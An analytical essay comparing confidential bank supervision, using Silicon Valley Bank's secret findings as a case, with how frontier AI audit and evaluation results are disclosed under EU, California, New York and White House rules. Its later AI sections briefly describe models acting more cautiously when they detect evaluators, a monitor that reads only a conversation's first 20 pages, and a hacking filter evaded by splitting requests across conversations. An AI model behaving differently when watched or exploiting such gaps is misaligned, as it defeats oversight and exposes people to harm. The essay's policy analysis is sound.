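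The largest banks' plans could change next. Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch But Not a Lower Bar* reports that FDIC chairman Travis Hill said the agency will discuss with the Federal Reserve whether to reconsider parts of the Dodd-Frank process. It also reports that the OCC withdrew its own recovery planning guidelines because it considered such plans duplicative and inherently speculative. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the May 2026 letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026).

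The public sections of the Dodd-Frank plans have firmer legal protection than the feedback letters. The agencies would have to amend the 2019 rule to abolish those sections. But the rule's feedback provision requires them only to send each company a letter, so they could stop publishing the letters without amending the rule.

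## Silicon Valley Bank and the release of findings after failure

California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on March 10, 2023. The bank then had 31 open supervisory findings, all secret. Seven weeks after the closure, the Federal Reserve published a list of them, along with the bank's past ratings and 25 documents that it normally keeps confidential. Outsiders can therefore compare what supervisors knew about a large bank with what investors could read at the time.

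### How the bank got into trouble

SVB served technology and life science companies and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. In 2022, rising interest rates lowered the bonds' value, and start-ups began to spend their deposits.

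A fall in the price of bonds that a US bank intends to hold to maturity doesn't reduce its reported capital, as with the bonds in European banks' banking books, though the bank must disclose the fall. At the end of 2022 SVB's parent held about $91 billion of such bonds. They had already lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as the bank's $15.5 billion of capital. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a further rise of 1 percentage point in interest rates would lower their value by about 6 percent, or $5.6 billion. The parent still reported a capital ratio of 12 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent at similar companies.

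On March 8, 2023, the parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, and on March 10 they asked for another $100 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Together, those requests came to about 85 percent of the bank's deposits.

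### The secret record beside the public one

The table compares the two records. Most of the secret entries come from the *Executive Summary* and the supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

| Period | What supervisors knew or did in secret | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2021 | Liquidity rated 1; composite and all other components rated 2 | Assets growing far faster than at other banks |
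| Q4 2021 | Six findings about liquidity, including one on the plan for raising emergency cash | Share price peaks on November 15 |
| Q1 2022 | No new findings among those still open at the failure | Deposits above $200 billion; 46 percent of the bank's assets in bonds held to maturity |
| Q2 2022 | Three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit | Bond losses become substantial; more investors bet against the shares |
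| Q3 2022 | Composite and management cut to 3, liquidity to 2; the company starts failing its own liquidity tests; supervisors plan a memorandum of understanding | Venture capital investment falls sharply |
| Q4 2022 | First finding about interest rate models; a memo to senior officials names liquidity as the greatest exposure in a recession | A filing on November 7 shows the bond losses; 94 percent of deposits uninsured at year-end |
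| Q1 2023 | A briefing for the Federal Reserve Board cites "significant safety and soundness risks"; the memorandum is still a draft | The chief executive describes a "strong balance sheet"; the Financial Times reports on the bonds |

The ratings gave a late and weak warning. From May 2021 until August 2022, a depositor with access to SVB's liquidity rating would have seen a 1, the best possible score. The text of the examination reports was more useful. In March 2019 examiners wrote that the bank's funding was concentrated and potentially volatile on short notice, but they still rated its liquidity 1. One reason was that a common measure of stable funding counted SVB's large uninsured accounts as core deposits.

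The findings showed liquidity problems nine months before the ratings did, but a reader would have had to pick out the important ones. About half of the 31 open findings on the Federal Reserve's list concern technology, data or outside vendors, while six concern liquidity and one concerns interest rates. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but until November 2022 they mentioned them only in written advisories or in conversation. Publishing every MRA would therefore have revealed little about the bond losses, which were already in the public accounts.

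Investors could not see how managers were responding to those risks. SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. After it began failing its liquidity tests that July, it switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too. An investor who had noticed the bond losses would have learned a great deal from these facts.

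### What investors had already noticed

Some investors had studied SVB closely. Short selling of its shares rose from April 2022, and investors knew about the losses on bonds held to maturity by November 7 at the latest, according to Fortune (2023). But on March 1, 2023, 12 stock analysts rated the shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and only one a "sell". The credit rating agencies had not changed their ratings since 2015.

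Investors had to consider SVB's bond losses together with its capital and uninsured deposits to see the danger, because the losses alone were not unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* cites a study which found that 10 percent of banks had larger unrealized losses than SVB, 10 percent had less capital and 1 percent had a higher share of uninsured deposits. If those three characteristics were unrelated, only one bank in 10,000 would be worse than SVB on all of them.

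SVB's auditor, KPMG, could have warned readers of the bank's accounts. It approved the annual accounts 14 days before the collapse without acknowledging at least six factors it knew could threaten the bank's survival, according to *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a minority staff report from the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Readers saw only the approval. An AI auditor who publishes a clean verdict but keeps serious doubts private could mislead people in the same way.

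### Whether publication would have brought a repair or a run

SVB could have fixed its problems most cheaply in November 2021. Its share price peaked 13 days after supervisors sent the six liquidity findings, so it could have raised capital on good terms. It could also have moved into shorter-term bonds before interest rates rose. Depositors would have had little reason to run, because the large bond losses had not yet appeared. Publishing the findings then would probably have done more good than harm, although investors might have ignored complaints about liquidity planning at a booming bank.

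By August 2022, when supervisors first downgraded the bank, its problems were much harder to fix. A bank that sells some of the bonds it had promised to hold to maturity generally has to revalue all of them at market prices, so a sale would have forced SVB to report losses on the whole portfolio. SVB could have tried to raise capital first, but when it announced a capital raise in March 2023, the announcement helped start the run. Many of its depositors were uninsured and knew one another, so publishing its composite rating of 3 could have started the run seven months sooner.

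Depositors had not reacted much to the bond losses in SVB's accounts, which were public for at least four months before the run. Clients withdrew money gradually during 2022 and ran only after an announcement that they all saw at once and took as a sign of distress. A surprise downgrade would have been a similar signal. If supervisors published ratings routinely, a rating of 3 might cause less alarm, and the leak about 11 large banks with a 3 for operational risk caused no run. But few of those banks could have been as exposed to a run as SVB was.

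An earlier run would not necessarily have been worse for the public, because interest rates were still rising in August 2022 and the bank might have failed with smaller losses, costing the insurance fund less. Kleymenova and Tomy found that banks failed sooner after orders were published, and those earlier failures may also have limited losses. Publication in 2021 might have saved SVB, but by 2022 it might only have made the bank fail sooner.

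A published stress test might not have exposed SVB's weakness either. SVB's first one was not due until 2024. If its scenario had included falling interest rates, as the 2025 and 2026 scenarios did, the bonds would have gained value and SVB could have passed.

### Whom the secrecy protected

Supervisors keep findings secret partly to give a bank time to recover. SVB failed almost seven months after its downgrade and made poor use of that time. Its managers had not finished arranging extra funding by March 2023, and in 2022 they did not test whether the bank could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility.

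The secrecy also shielded slow supervisors from criticism. In late 2021, the new examination team considered rating the parent's governance deficient. Officials decided they didn't have enough support for a downgrade so soon after the previous team's satisfactory rating. They spent more than seven months drafting the memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Federal Reserve Board staff rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022. The inspector general later found "multiple instances" in which supervisors should have acted earlier or more strongly, Banking Dive reported.

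The US rule on publishing formal orders put no pressure on these officials, because they never issued a formal order, and even the memorandum would have been secret.

The confidentiality rule that was supposed to protect SVB also helped its chief executive, Greg Becker, keep a position of public trust. He sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised SVB. After discussing the downgrade, senior officials considered removing him from the board but decided against it "to avoid revealing confidential supervisory information", according to ABA Banking Journal (2023).

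Secrecy seems to have protected SVB's managers and supervisors more than its depositors. But SVB's record is public only because the bank failed. Other banks may have received similar findings and quietly fixed the problems, and their records are still secret.

### Reviews that follow a costly failure

When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than an estimated $50 million, section 38(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires the inspector general of the bank's federal supervisor to find out why the loss occurred, review how the agency supervised the bank, and recommend changes where appropriate. That threshold is less than 0.6 percent of Larkmoor's assets. By May 2023 the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost the fund $16.1 billion, and the inspector general published the review that September.

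Whether a bank's examination reports stay secret therefore depends partly on whether the bank survives. If Larkmoor fails expensively, the public will learn how the OCC supervised it, but if it recovers, its reports will stay confidential, for at least 25 years under the OCC's proposal. The threat of a public review after a failure gives examiners a reason to act, but also a reason to record every small weakness so that nobody can later accuse them of missing one.

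Releasing findings only after a failure should make managers only slightly less candid. In the earlier calculation, publication cost Larkmoor $8 million whenever a problem became known. If the public learns of the problem only after a failure, and managers put the chance of failure at 2 percent, the expected cost is $160,000. Managers who fear lawsuits after a failure might still be guarded, but they would face that risk anyway.

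The duty to review a failure is separate from the decision to publish the original documents. The Federal Reserve Board chose to publish SVB's examination reports, ratings letters and draft memorandum because it judged that the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for secrecy, but a different board could have refused. To ensure both review and publication, an AI regulator could decide beforehand which incidents require a review and which documents it will release.

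Reviews of failures can also mislead the public. Suppose 20 banks each have about 30 open findings and one of them fails. The public sees only that bank's list and may conclude that a long list predicts failure, even though the other 19 banks had equally long lists and survived. The Federal Reserve reported that SVB had about three times as many findings as its peers, but outsiders can't check the comparison because the peers' findings are confidential.

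### The argument over the record since 2025

The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote the April 2023 review in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says that none of them had directly supervised SVB, and warns that a longer review could lead to different conclusions. The staff blamed SVB's managers first, then supervisors who were slow to understand the risks and act on them. They also blamed weaker rules adopted since 2018 and pressure on examiners to be less assertive.

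Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, has since commissioned another review from a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies the new review by citing the speed and limited scope of the first. The initial findings came out in September 2026. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, they attribute the bank's failure to a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, and reject deregulation and social media as causes.

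In October Bowman said supervisors had known about SVB's interest rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before it failed. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) also reports her claim that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 required the bank to address its core financial risks. That claim seems too strong, since six findings on the published list were about liquidity. But those six mostly called for better plans, tests and limits, and their titles don't mention holding more cash or fewer long-term bonds. A witness had made a similar complaint in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), comparing the examinations to management consulting. Outsiders can judge this dispute only because the Federal Reserve released the record.

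Critics in the Senate suspect Bowman's motives. A letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) suggested that the new review might waste money, since at least three government reviews already existed. Another Senate Banking Committee letter warned that it could be an attempt to shift blame from the deregulation Bowman had voted for. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the preliminary version mainly reassesses three of the earlier reviews. Neither the 2023 review nor the new one is neutral, since the Federal Reserve's staff were reviewing their own institution in 2023 and Bowman chose the firm that is now reviewing policies she supported.

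The reformers disagree about what the public should see. Mehran and Spatt want supervisors to publish examination ratings. Publishing SVB's ratings would have reassured depositors for most of the time they needed a warning, though supervisors might have checked the bank's liquidity more carefully before rating it 1, the best rating, if they had expected to publish the result. The Senate subcommittee's minority staff want to reform how the government regulates auditors, so that investors learn more from companies' accounts.

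Bowman has focused on how supervisors make decisions. In a speech carried by the BIS, an organization of central banks, she presented the Federal Reserve's new operating principles as a way to make supervision more transparent and accountable. The public can learn from them what examiners should look for, but not what examiners found at any particular bank. In *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman also argued that more findings don't mean better supervision. SVB's list supports that claim, and it suggests that depositors would learn little if supervisors published only the number of findings at each bank. Supervisors could instead publish how long they take to act after a downgrade, without naming the banks. That would have exposed delays like the one at SVB without giving depositors a reason to run.

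## What is published from frontier AI audits now

None of the four main sets of rules for frontier AI developers makes a company publish an outside auditor's full report. The European Union and California require summaries, which the developer writes. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, appears to require no publication.

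| Rules | Who receives the fullest findings | What the public gets | What developers may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | A summary, if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | The developer; the state gets incident reports and some summaries | The developer's safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
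| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer; the state gets incident reports | The developer's safety framework | Similar material |
| White House Accord | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing that the signatories have promised | Everything |

### Summaries under the European and state rules

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. A signatory sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each of its riskiest models. Under the code, independent evaluators should normally also test these models, and the developer attaches their reports where confidentiality agreements allow. As with a bank's resolution plan, an official body reads the long version and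 the public gets a shorter one.

The code also requires someone to check how well the company manages risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But the company can decide whether employees or outsiders do the checking, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. A developer that hires them can describe their conclusions in its own words, but the law prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

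A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted original for five years. Larkmoor, by contrast, may not reveal that it has received an MRA. The state exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, much as Exemption 8 protects bank examinations. Starting in 2027, it will publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

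California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to "consider" delaying a release is much harder to break than a promise to delay it whenever a model fails a specified test.

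New York's law is similar to California's but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and has long experience with confidential examinations.

### What the White House Accord leaves to the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page Accord on September 29. It describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) summarizes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

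- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Mascellino's summary includes no duty to publish the auditor's report. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House announced in December, and none of them is a deadline for publishing the report. A company could therefore meet its commitments without telling the public anything its auditor found.

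No public authority is part of this chain of reporting either. An examiner who sends Larkmoor's directors a critical report works for an agency that can follow up with an order. The Accord provides no penalty if an AI developer's board ignores its auditor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

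Each company has promised to hire its auditor by December 31 but has until January 31 to put in place minimum internal standards for its safety controls, so the auditor may start work before there are any standards to check. Stan points out that the audit has no deadline. The companies also aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, which may be too early for it to read any findings.

The Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might, for example, review controls it helped design or agree to leave out the biggest risks. Customers could then mistake a favorable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants reports to state their scope,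 limits and important findings clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers to use them. The gap she describes is real, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add a publication rule at one of those meetings. Any company that expected worse audit results than its rivals would have a reason to oppose the rule.

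The US government's own testing is not very open either. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, an independent division of the department, to report informally to a White House office. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the government's voluntary AI testing framework, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Congress wrote a specific exemption for bank examinations but has not passed one for AI tests.

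### Results published by evaluators and by developers

Some evaluators publish results themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes some results from its tests of AI models. Such an evaluator might report, for example, that a named model broke into a simulated company network in nine out of ten attempts.

If the evaluator also reports that nobody was defending the simulated network, readers can judge how much the result reveals about attacks on real companies. They could not judge this from a verdict of "high risk" or "acceptable" alone. Similarly, investors could apply a harsher scenario to European banks once they had the banks' exposures.

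An evaluator shows its independence most clearly when it publishes results that contradict a developer's own account. But if it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, it has a reason not to publish such results, because a developer that disliked its reports could cooperate less.

A system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, can include an outside assessment. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, for example, summarized tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own. METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI decided how much of the assessment to put in the card and where.

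METR published a longer report on GPT-5 on its own website. METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and that the other reports on its site had not required such approval. So METR learned more about GPT-5 than it usually did about a model, and in return let OpenAI veto what it published.

### The right to publish without consent

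Developers have since promised evaluators more freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams, and be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One source described two possible precautions, having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Either could protect secrets but make the audits worse. An engineer might not admit to doubts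 in front of a colleague assigned to watch, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't tell whether its problems are unusual.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. If that is right, at least some evaluators still couldn't publish in October without consent.

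Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Some unfavorable findings, however, also fall into the categories that can be redacted. For example, an evaluator might discover that a developer's monitoring software reads only the first 20 pages of a conversation, so a user could ask for dangerous help on page 21. That finding describes a proprietary system and would help an attacker, so the developer could honestly redact it on security grounds.

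Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His objection goes too far in this example, because publishing the 20-page limit before the developer had fixed it would be reckless. But the evaluator could still report that it had found a serious weakness in monitoring and removed the details for security. The law professor Lilian Edwards, whom Krywko also interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". If she is right, it matters who settles disagreements over them. In the Fleet case a judge could read the examiners' documents privately and decide, but an AI evaluator that disagrees with a redaction may have only its contract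 to rely on.

Securities law may eventually force AI companies to disclose some audit findings. Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible share offerings, and Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus already warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A listed developer that praised its safeguards while hiding a damning audit could face a suit like the one against Fleet. It would also lack Fleet's excuse, because no regulation forbids an AI company to disclose its auditor's findings.

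### How much the safety frameworks commit developers to

An auditor can check whether a developer has kept its promises only if the promises are specific. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured this for 12 companies' published frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company's overall score is a weighted average:

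score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆₅s₆₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆₅)

Here s is the score on one criterion and w is its weight. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best company on each criterion. Suppose there are only two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 80 percent on the first and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 and 60. Their overall scores are 40 and 30 percent, but the peer ceiling is 70. For the real companies, the peer ceiling was 54 percent, three times their median score.

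| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can copy established practices from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. On risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

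All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An auditor could not easily show that a company had broken a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk, whereas anyone could see that Regions Financial's projected capital was below 4 percent in the 2009 stress test. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly justifying it. Outsiders can't easily judge whether such revisions are sensible without a record of the changes.

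These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from what is written. They scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. The study dates from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so companies may have improved their frameworks since.

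In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that external assessments concentrated on particular technical questions, such as whether a model could deceive its users or carry out cyberattacks. They saw little evidence that outsiders were checking companies' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. The public was getting the equivalent of some stress test results but hardly anything like a bank examination. The auditors hired under the Accord are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, which would be a step toward an examination, but the public may never learn what they find.

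### Access, independence and results that expire

Evaluators who are free to publish still need useful findings to report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, because even a million documents can be useless to them. He also argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, or it can't audit that role's work.

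Working inside the company would let evaluators have those conversations, but it could also make them less critical. Chiodo worries that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize people who are almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Bank examiners face this risk too, but their agency hires and pays them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

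Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that opponents have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. If the complaint is that these evaluators exaggerate risks, publishing their methods and results would let skeptics check.

A model may also behave differently during a test. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to be an AI company's employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. A published result could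 therefore describe the test accurately and still understate the risk in ordinary use. Banks also prepare for stress tests, but their loans don't change because an examiner is reviewing them.

Delay is a further problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. If an audit takes 60 days and arguing over redactions takes another 30, the report comes out 20 days before the next model. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behavior to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about governance last longer because companies seldom change who can stop a release. A report on that would still be useful several models later.

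## Which AI audit findings the banking precedents would publish

Several researchers and advocacy groups want governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. Most of their proposals would give officials the access a bank examiner has and keep much of what the officials learn confidential. Publicity can destroy a bank but doesn't usually make an AI model more dangerous, so banking's reasons for secrecy apply to some AI findings better than to others.

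### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills describes supervision as a combination of two powers with roots in banking. Officials can gather private information, for example by reading internal documents and interviewing staff, and they have discretion over how to respond. He proposes a law prohibiting certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices among companies. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release or revoke a license.

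Wills warns that secrets could leak and that hackers might target supervisors, but his summary doesn't discuss which findings to publish. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, partly because supervision gives officials so much discretion. If the findings stay secret, outsiders can't easily judge how officials use that discretion.

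*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, explains that promising confidentiality is one of the main ways supervisors win cooperation, but that secrecy also makes it easier for them to become too lenient or too demanding. The remedies it borrows from Wills include rotating supervisors at least every five years and examining the same issue at several companies at once, neither of which requires publication.

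*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the US policy group ARI, has more detailed rules on what to publish. A standing federal team, modeled on those that the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks, would examine each developer's safety practices. Developers would publish their safety frameworks and, with each model release, their evaluation results. They would also report confidentially to the government every quarter on how much of their research they had automated with AI. The public would get summaries of only the part of these reports that covers safety, evaluation and oversight, plus a government report combining the companies' figures.

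*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that companies publish their computing use, safety test results and number of incidents, following the Basel rules on bank disclosure. More sensitive reports would go to a government clearinghouse. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation.

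Other proposals borrow from elsewhere in finance. The Trump administration was considering a watchdog like FINRA, the private body that oversees US securities firms, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

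### Where AI developers differ from banks

| Question | Banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Can publicity itself cause the harm? | Yes, through a run | Usually not, unless the finding helps an attacker |
| Must the company give access? | Yes | Mostly not; access depends on contracts |
| Would the findings help an attacker? | A few would, such as penetration test results | Many findings about safeguards would |
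| Is there a common test? | Yes, for capital in a recession | Not for overall safety |
| Who can fund or enforce a repair? | Supervisors can order one, and governments have sometimes supplied capital | The developer can often pay, but usually nobody can compel it |

One of banking's main reasons for hiding bad results is much weaker in AI. Depositors who read that a bank is weak can make it fail by withdrawing their money, but an AI model doesn't become more dangerous when customers read that it is dangerous and cancel their subscriptions. The developer loses revenue and might cut its safety staff, but it has more time to avoid those cuts than a bank has to stop a run.

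Market pressure, one of the main reasons for publishing these findings, is also weaker for AI developers than for banks. Mehta points out that lenders continuously reprice a bank's risk, while no market does this for an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues add that some developers give little priority to selling to businesses, or to releasing products at all, so customers have little influence over them. Publication would have to work largely through voters, courts, regulators and people who can protect themselves.

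A bank can't refuse an examination, whereas most AI developers can refuse an audit or negotiate its terms. A law like the one Wills proposes would change that, but staff could still keep their worries to themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on checking whether developers keep their safety promises, says some employees will probably withhold information because they fear retaliation or legal trouble. It says even a detailed report to a regulator could lead them to do so. It gives no data from AI audits to support this.

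Unlike a list of Larkmoor's late loans, which is useless to a thief, a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards is close to a set of instructions for getting past them.

The Federal Reserve can test 32 banks against the same hypothetical recession because they all measure capital in a similar way. According to the essay on continuous supervision, AI has no consensus on how to measure a model's safety. Bank supervisors don't have a precise target for overall safety either. Tarullo (2026) observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so critics can blame supervisors at least partly for almost any failure. An AI regulator with an equally vague goal would have trouble explaining what a published grade meant.

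Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of a government backstop for banks, because no central bank can reverse the damage with money if a dangerous system spreads. But as long as a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch off a feature or delay a release while it fixes the problem. The developer loses those options once people have downloaded the model.

The power to compel a repair is often missing. ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous activity at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a blueprint one AI developer had put to policymakers states liability for severe harm only as a principle, even though that liability would give force to the developer's other duties.

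### Six findings from an imaginary audit

Suppose an auditor examines Pellworth, an imaginary AI developer about to release a model. The auditor reports six findings to the company's board and to a regulator that can order repairs.

| Finding | Closest banking case | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The model broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks | A stress test result | Now, with the model's release |
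| Users can get past the filter on hacking requests by splitting a request across several conversations | A penetration test of a bank's systems | After repair |
| Managers can overrule the safety team without recording why | An MRA | After a fixed delay of about a year |
| An overall grade of 3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 | A CAMELS rating | Only to the regulator, for now |
| Pellworth published no risk summary for its last model, though the law required one | A formal order | Now, once the regulator confirms the breach |
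| The plan for shutting the model down in an emergency has gaps | A resolution plan | A summary now; sensitive details only to the regulator |

The choices in the last column are inferences from the banking cases. AI research supports some of the reasons for them but has not tested the choices themselves.

Network owners can learn from the capability score what attackers may soon be able to do, and publishing it doesn't teach attackers how to do it. Evaluators already publish comparable results, such as METR's estimate for GPT-5. A high score might attract criminals to the model, but they could discover a released model's abilities by trying it. The risk is greater for a model that Pellworth uses only internally, because thieves might learn from the score that it is worth stealing. The regulator should therefore see that model's score before the public does. But Mehta notes that companies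 often use their most capable models internally before release, and some might never release them. A publication deadline, such as six months after internal use begins, would stop Pellworth from keeping the score secret indefinitely.

Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried. Mehta proposes a measure that adds up, over all testers,

hours × independence × access

Independence is scored up to 1. Access is scored 1 for a tester who can inspect the model's internals and 0.2 for one who can only send it prompts, though Mehta calls these weights illustrative. On this measure, 1,000 hours of prompting by fully independent testers count as 200 weighted hours, the same as 200 hours with full access. If Pellworth's model had broken into no networks, that result would be much less reassuring after 200 weighted hours than after 5,000.

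Pellworth should tell the regulator about the flaw in its filter immediately, but publish how to exploit it only after fixing it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies commonly have policies for the responsible disclosure of security flaws by outsiders, and recommend similar norms for AI. But the public bears the risk until the flaw is fixed, and Pellworth has less reason to hurry if nobody knows about it. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software after a deadline lets users protect themselves. The victims of a hacker who uses Pellworth's model can't repair its filter, so publishing the method would mostly help attackers. Instead, the regulator could announce after, say, 90 days that a serious weakness remained, without explaining how to exploit it. If the danger was great enough, the regulator could order Pellworth to switch off the affected feature.

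The auditor learned about the overruled safety team from an engineer, who might have said nothing if the finding had been due to appear in the newspapers a week later. Delaying publication gives managers time to fix the problem and makes it less damaging to admit. If Gomez and colleagues are right that findings about governance go out of date slowly, a year-old finding would still be useful.

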